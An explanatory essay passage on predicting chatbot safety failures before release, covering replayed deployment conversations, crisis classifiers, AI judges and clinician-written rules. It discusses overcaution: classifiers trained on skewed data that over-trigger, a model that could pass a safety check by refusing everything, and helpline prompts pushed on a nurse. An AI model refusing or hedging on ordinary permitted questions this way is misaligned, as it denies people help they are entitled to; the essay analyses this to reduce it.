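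To estimate how often a new model will fail in real use, a developer can replay old conversations with it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and used GPT-5 to label the responses. They compared the predictions with those from a standard test made of prompts that had caused failures before. When the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard test, which is close to chance. This is another reason for caution about the automated scores for sensitive conversations, since those tests also came from known failures.

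OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of replaying at one failure in 200,000 messages. A model that responds badly to 5% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania would fail at that rate. The AI labels also become a problem, because if the AI judge wrongly rejects one good response in 10,000, it will raise 20 false alarms for every real failure. Experts could review the rejected responses for $84 per real failure, but they would not see any failure that the judge had accepted.

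### Over-refusal and the price of a mistake

Training on many more dangerous prompts than users actually send can make a model too cautious. Suppose half the messages in a crisis classifier's training data come from users in crisis, but only one in 10,000 messages does in real use. A score of 99% means the odds of a crisis are 99 to 1 based on the training data. In real use the odds are 9,999 times lower, so the true chance is about 1%.

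Responding with care at a 1% chance of a crisis may still be right. If missing a crisis does 1,000 times as much harm as offering a helpline to someone who does not need it, the model should offer one whenever the chance exceeds about 0.1%. But a classifier trained on the half-and-half data that acts whenever its estimate exceeds 50% starts acting at a true chance of 0.01%, which makes sense only if a missed crisis is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. By choosing how many dangerous prompts to include, the developer has chosen how heavily to weigh missed crises against false alarms, perhaps without noticing.

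Reward models are less exposed to this problem. They learn which response to a given prompt is better, so adding crisis prompts need not change how they score responses to other prompts, provided they can tell the two apart. The risk lies in harmless prompts that resemble crisis prompts, such as a novelist's question about poisons. A screening classifier with 20% precision finds many of these, because 4,000 of its 5,000 flagged messages are false alarms. If the experts also compare responses to some of these false alarms and prefer normal, helpful answers, the reward model can learn which prompts don't call for caution.

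How much over-caution is acceptable depends on the setting. Ziegler and colleagues set their classifier so strictly that it rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but the quality of the stories hardly suffered because the system could write another continuation. The same strictness would do more harm when a patient asks about a drug dose, because the patient needs an answer to that question.

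OpenAI's addendum checks whether the updated model avoided prohibited content but reports no measure of over-refusal, so a model could pass by refusing everything. In a May 2026 follow-up, OpenAI tested summaries that give ChatGPT safety-related context, and users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without them. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but a sample of those chats will contain very few questions from novelists about poisons, so a developer should test such questions separately.

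Stakes-weighted allocation is sensitive to how much worse a missed crisis is than a needless warning, which nobody can measure precisely. Setting a fixed minimum number of prompts for each kind of danger avoids some of the guesswork. With 300 prompts for each of the three kinds in OpenAI's table, one rating each would cost $3,600 at $4 a label. The developer would still have to decide which dangers deserve a minimum, but not how many ordinary prompts one suicide prompt is worth. Labels are also not always more useful on more dangerous prompts. In the *Hybrid preferences* experiments, prompts of moderate safety concern gained the most from human labels.

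### Written rules in place of labels

Experts might do more good by writing rules than by labelling responses. $10,000 would pay for either 2,500 quick labels or 80 hours of a clinician's time at $125 an hour. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and what good and bad responses look like. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies, and OpenAI used the guides to train the model and measure its behaviour. An AI judge can apply such a guide to 100,000 responses for about $1,000.

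Rules are best for decisions that come up repeatedly. Clinicians need to decide only once that a model should not confirm a user's belief that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Labelling hundreds of similar conversations would teach the same thing slowly, and inconsistent labels could make it harder to learn. Rules can also cover situations that are not yet in the data, which matters most when examples are so few.

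Evidence from experts suggests that rules will not replace all labels. In HealthBench, differences between the written criteria explained at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so clearer criteria alone would probably leave most disagreements in place. In Lin, Hirota and colleagues' study, written criteria also made a model worse at matching most of the business experts.

An AI judge will also apply a bad rule as consistently as a good one. If the guide tells the model to recommend a helpline whenever a user mentions suicide, the judge will reward responses that do so, even when the user is a nurse asking how to assess a patient. Experts can catch such mistakes by labelling a few hundred screened prompts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Where they disagree with the judge, they can check whether the judge misapplied the rule or the rule needs an exception.
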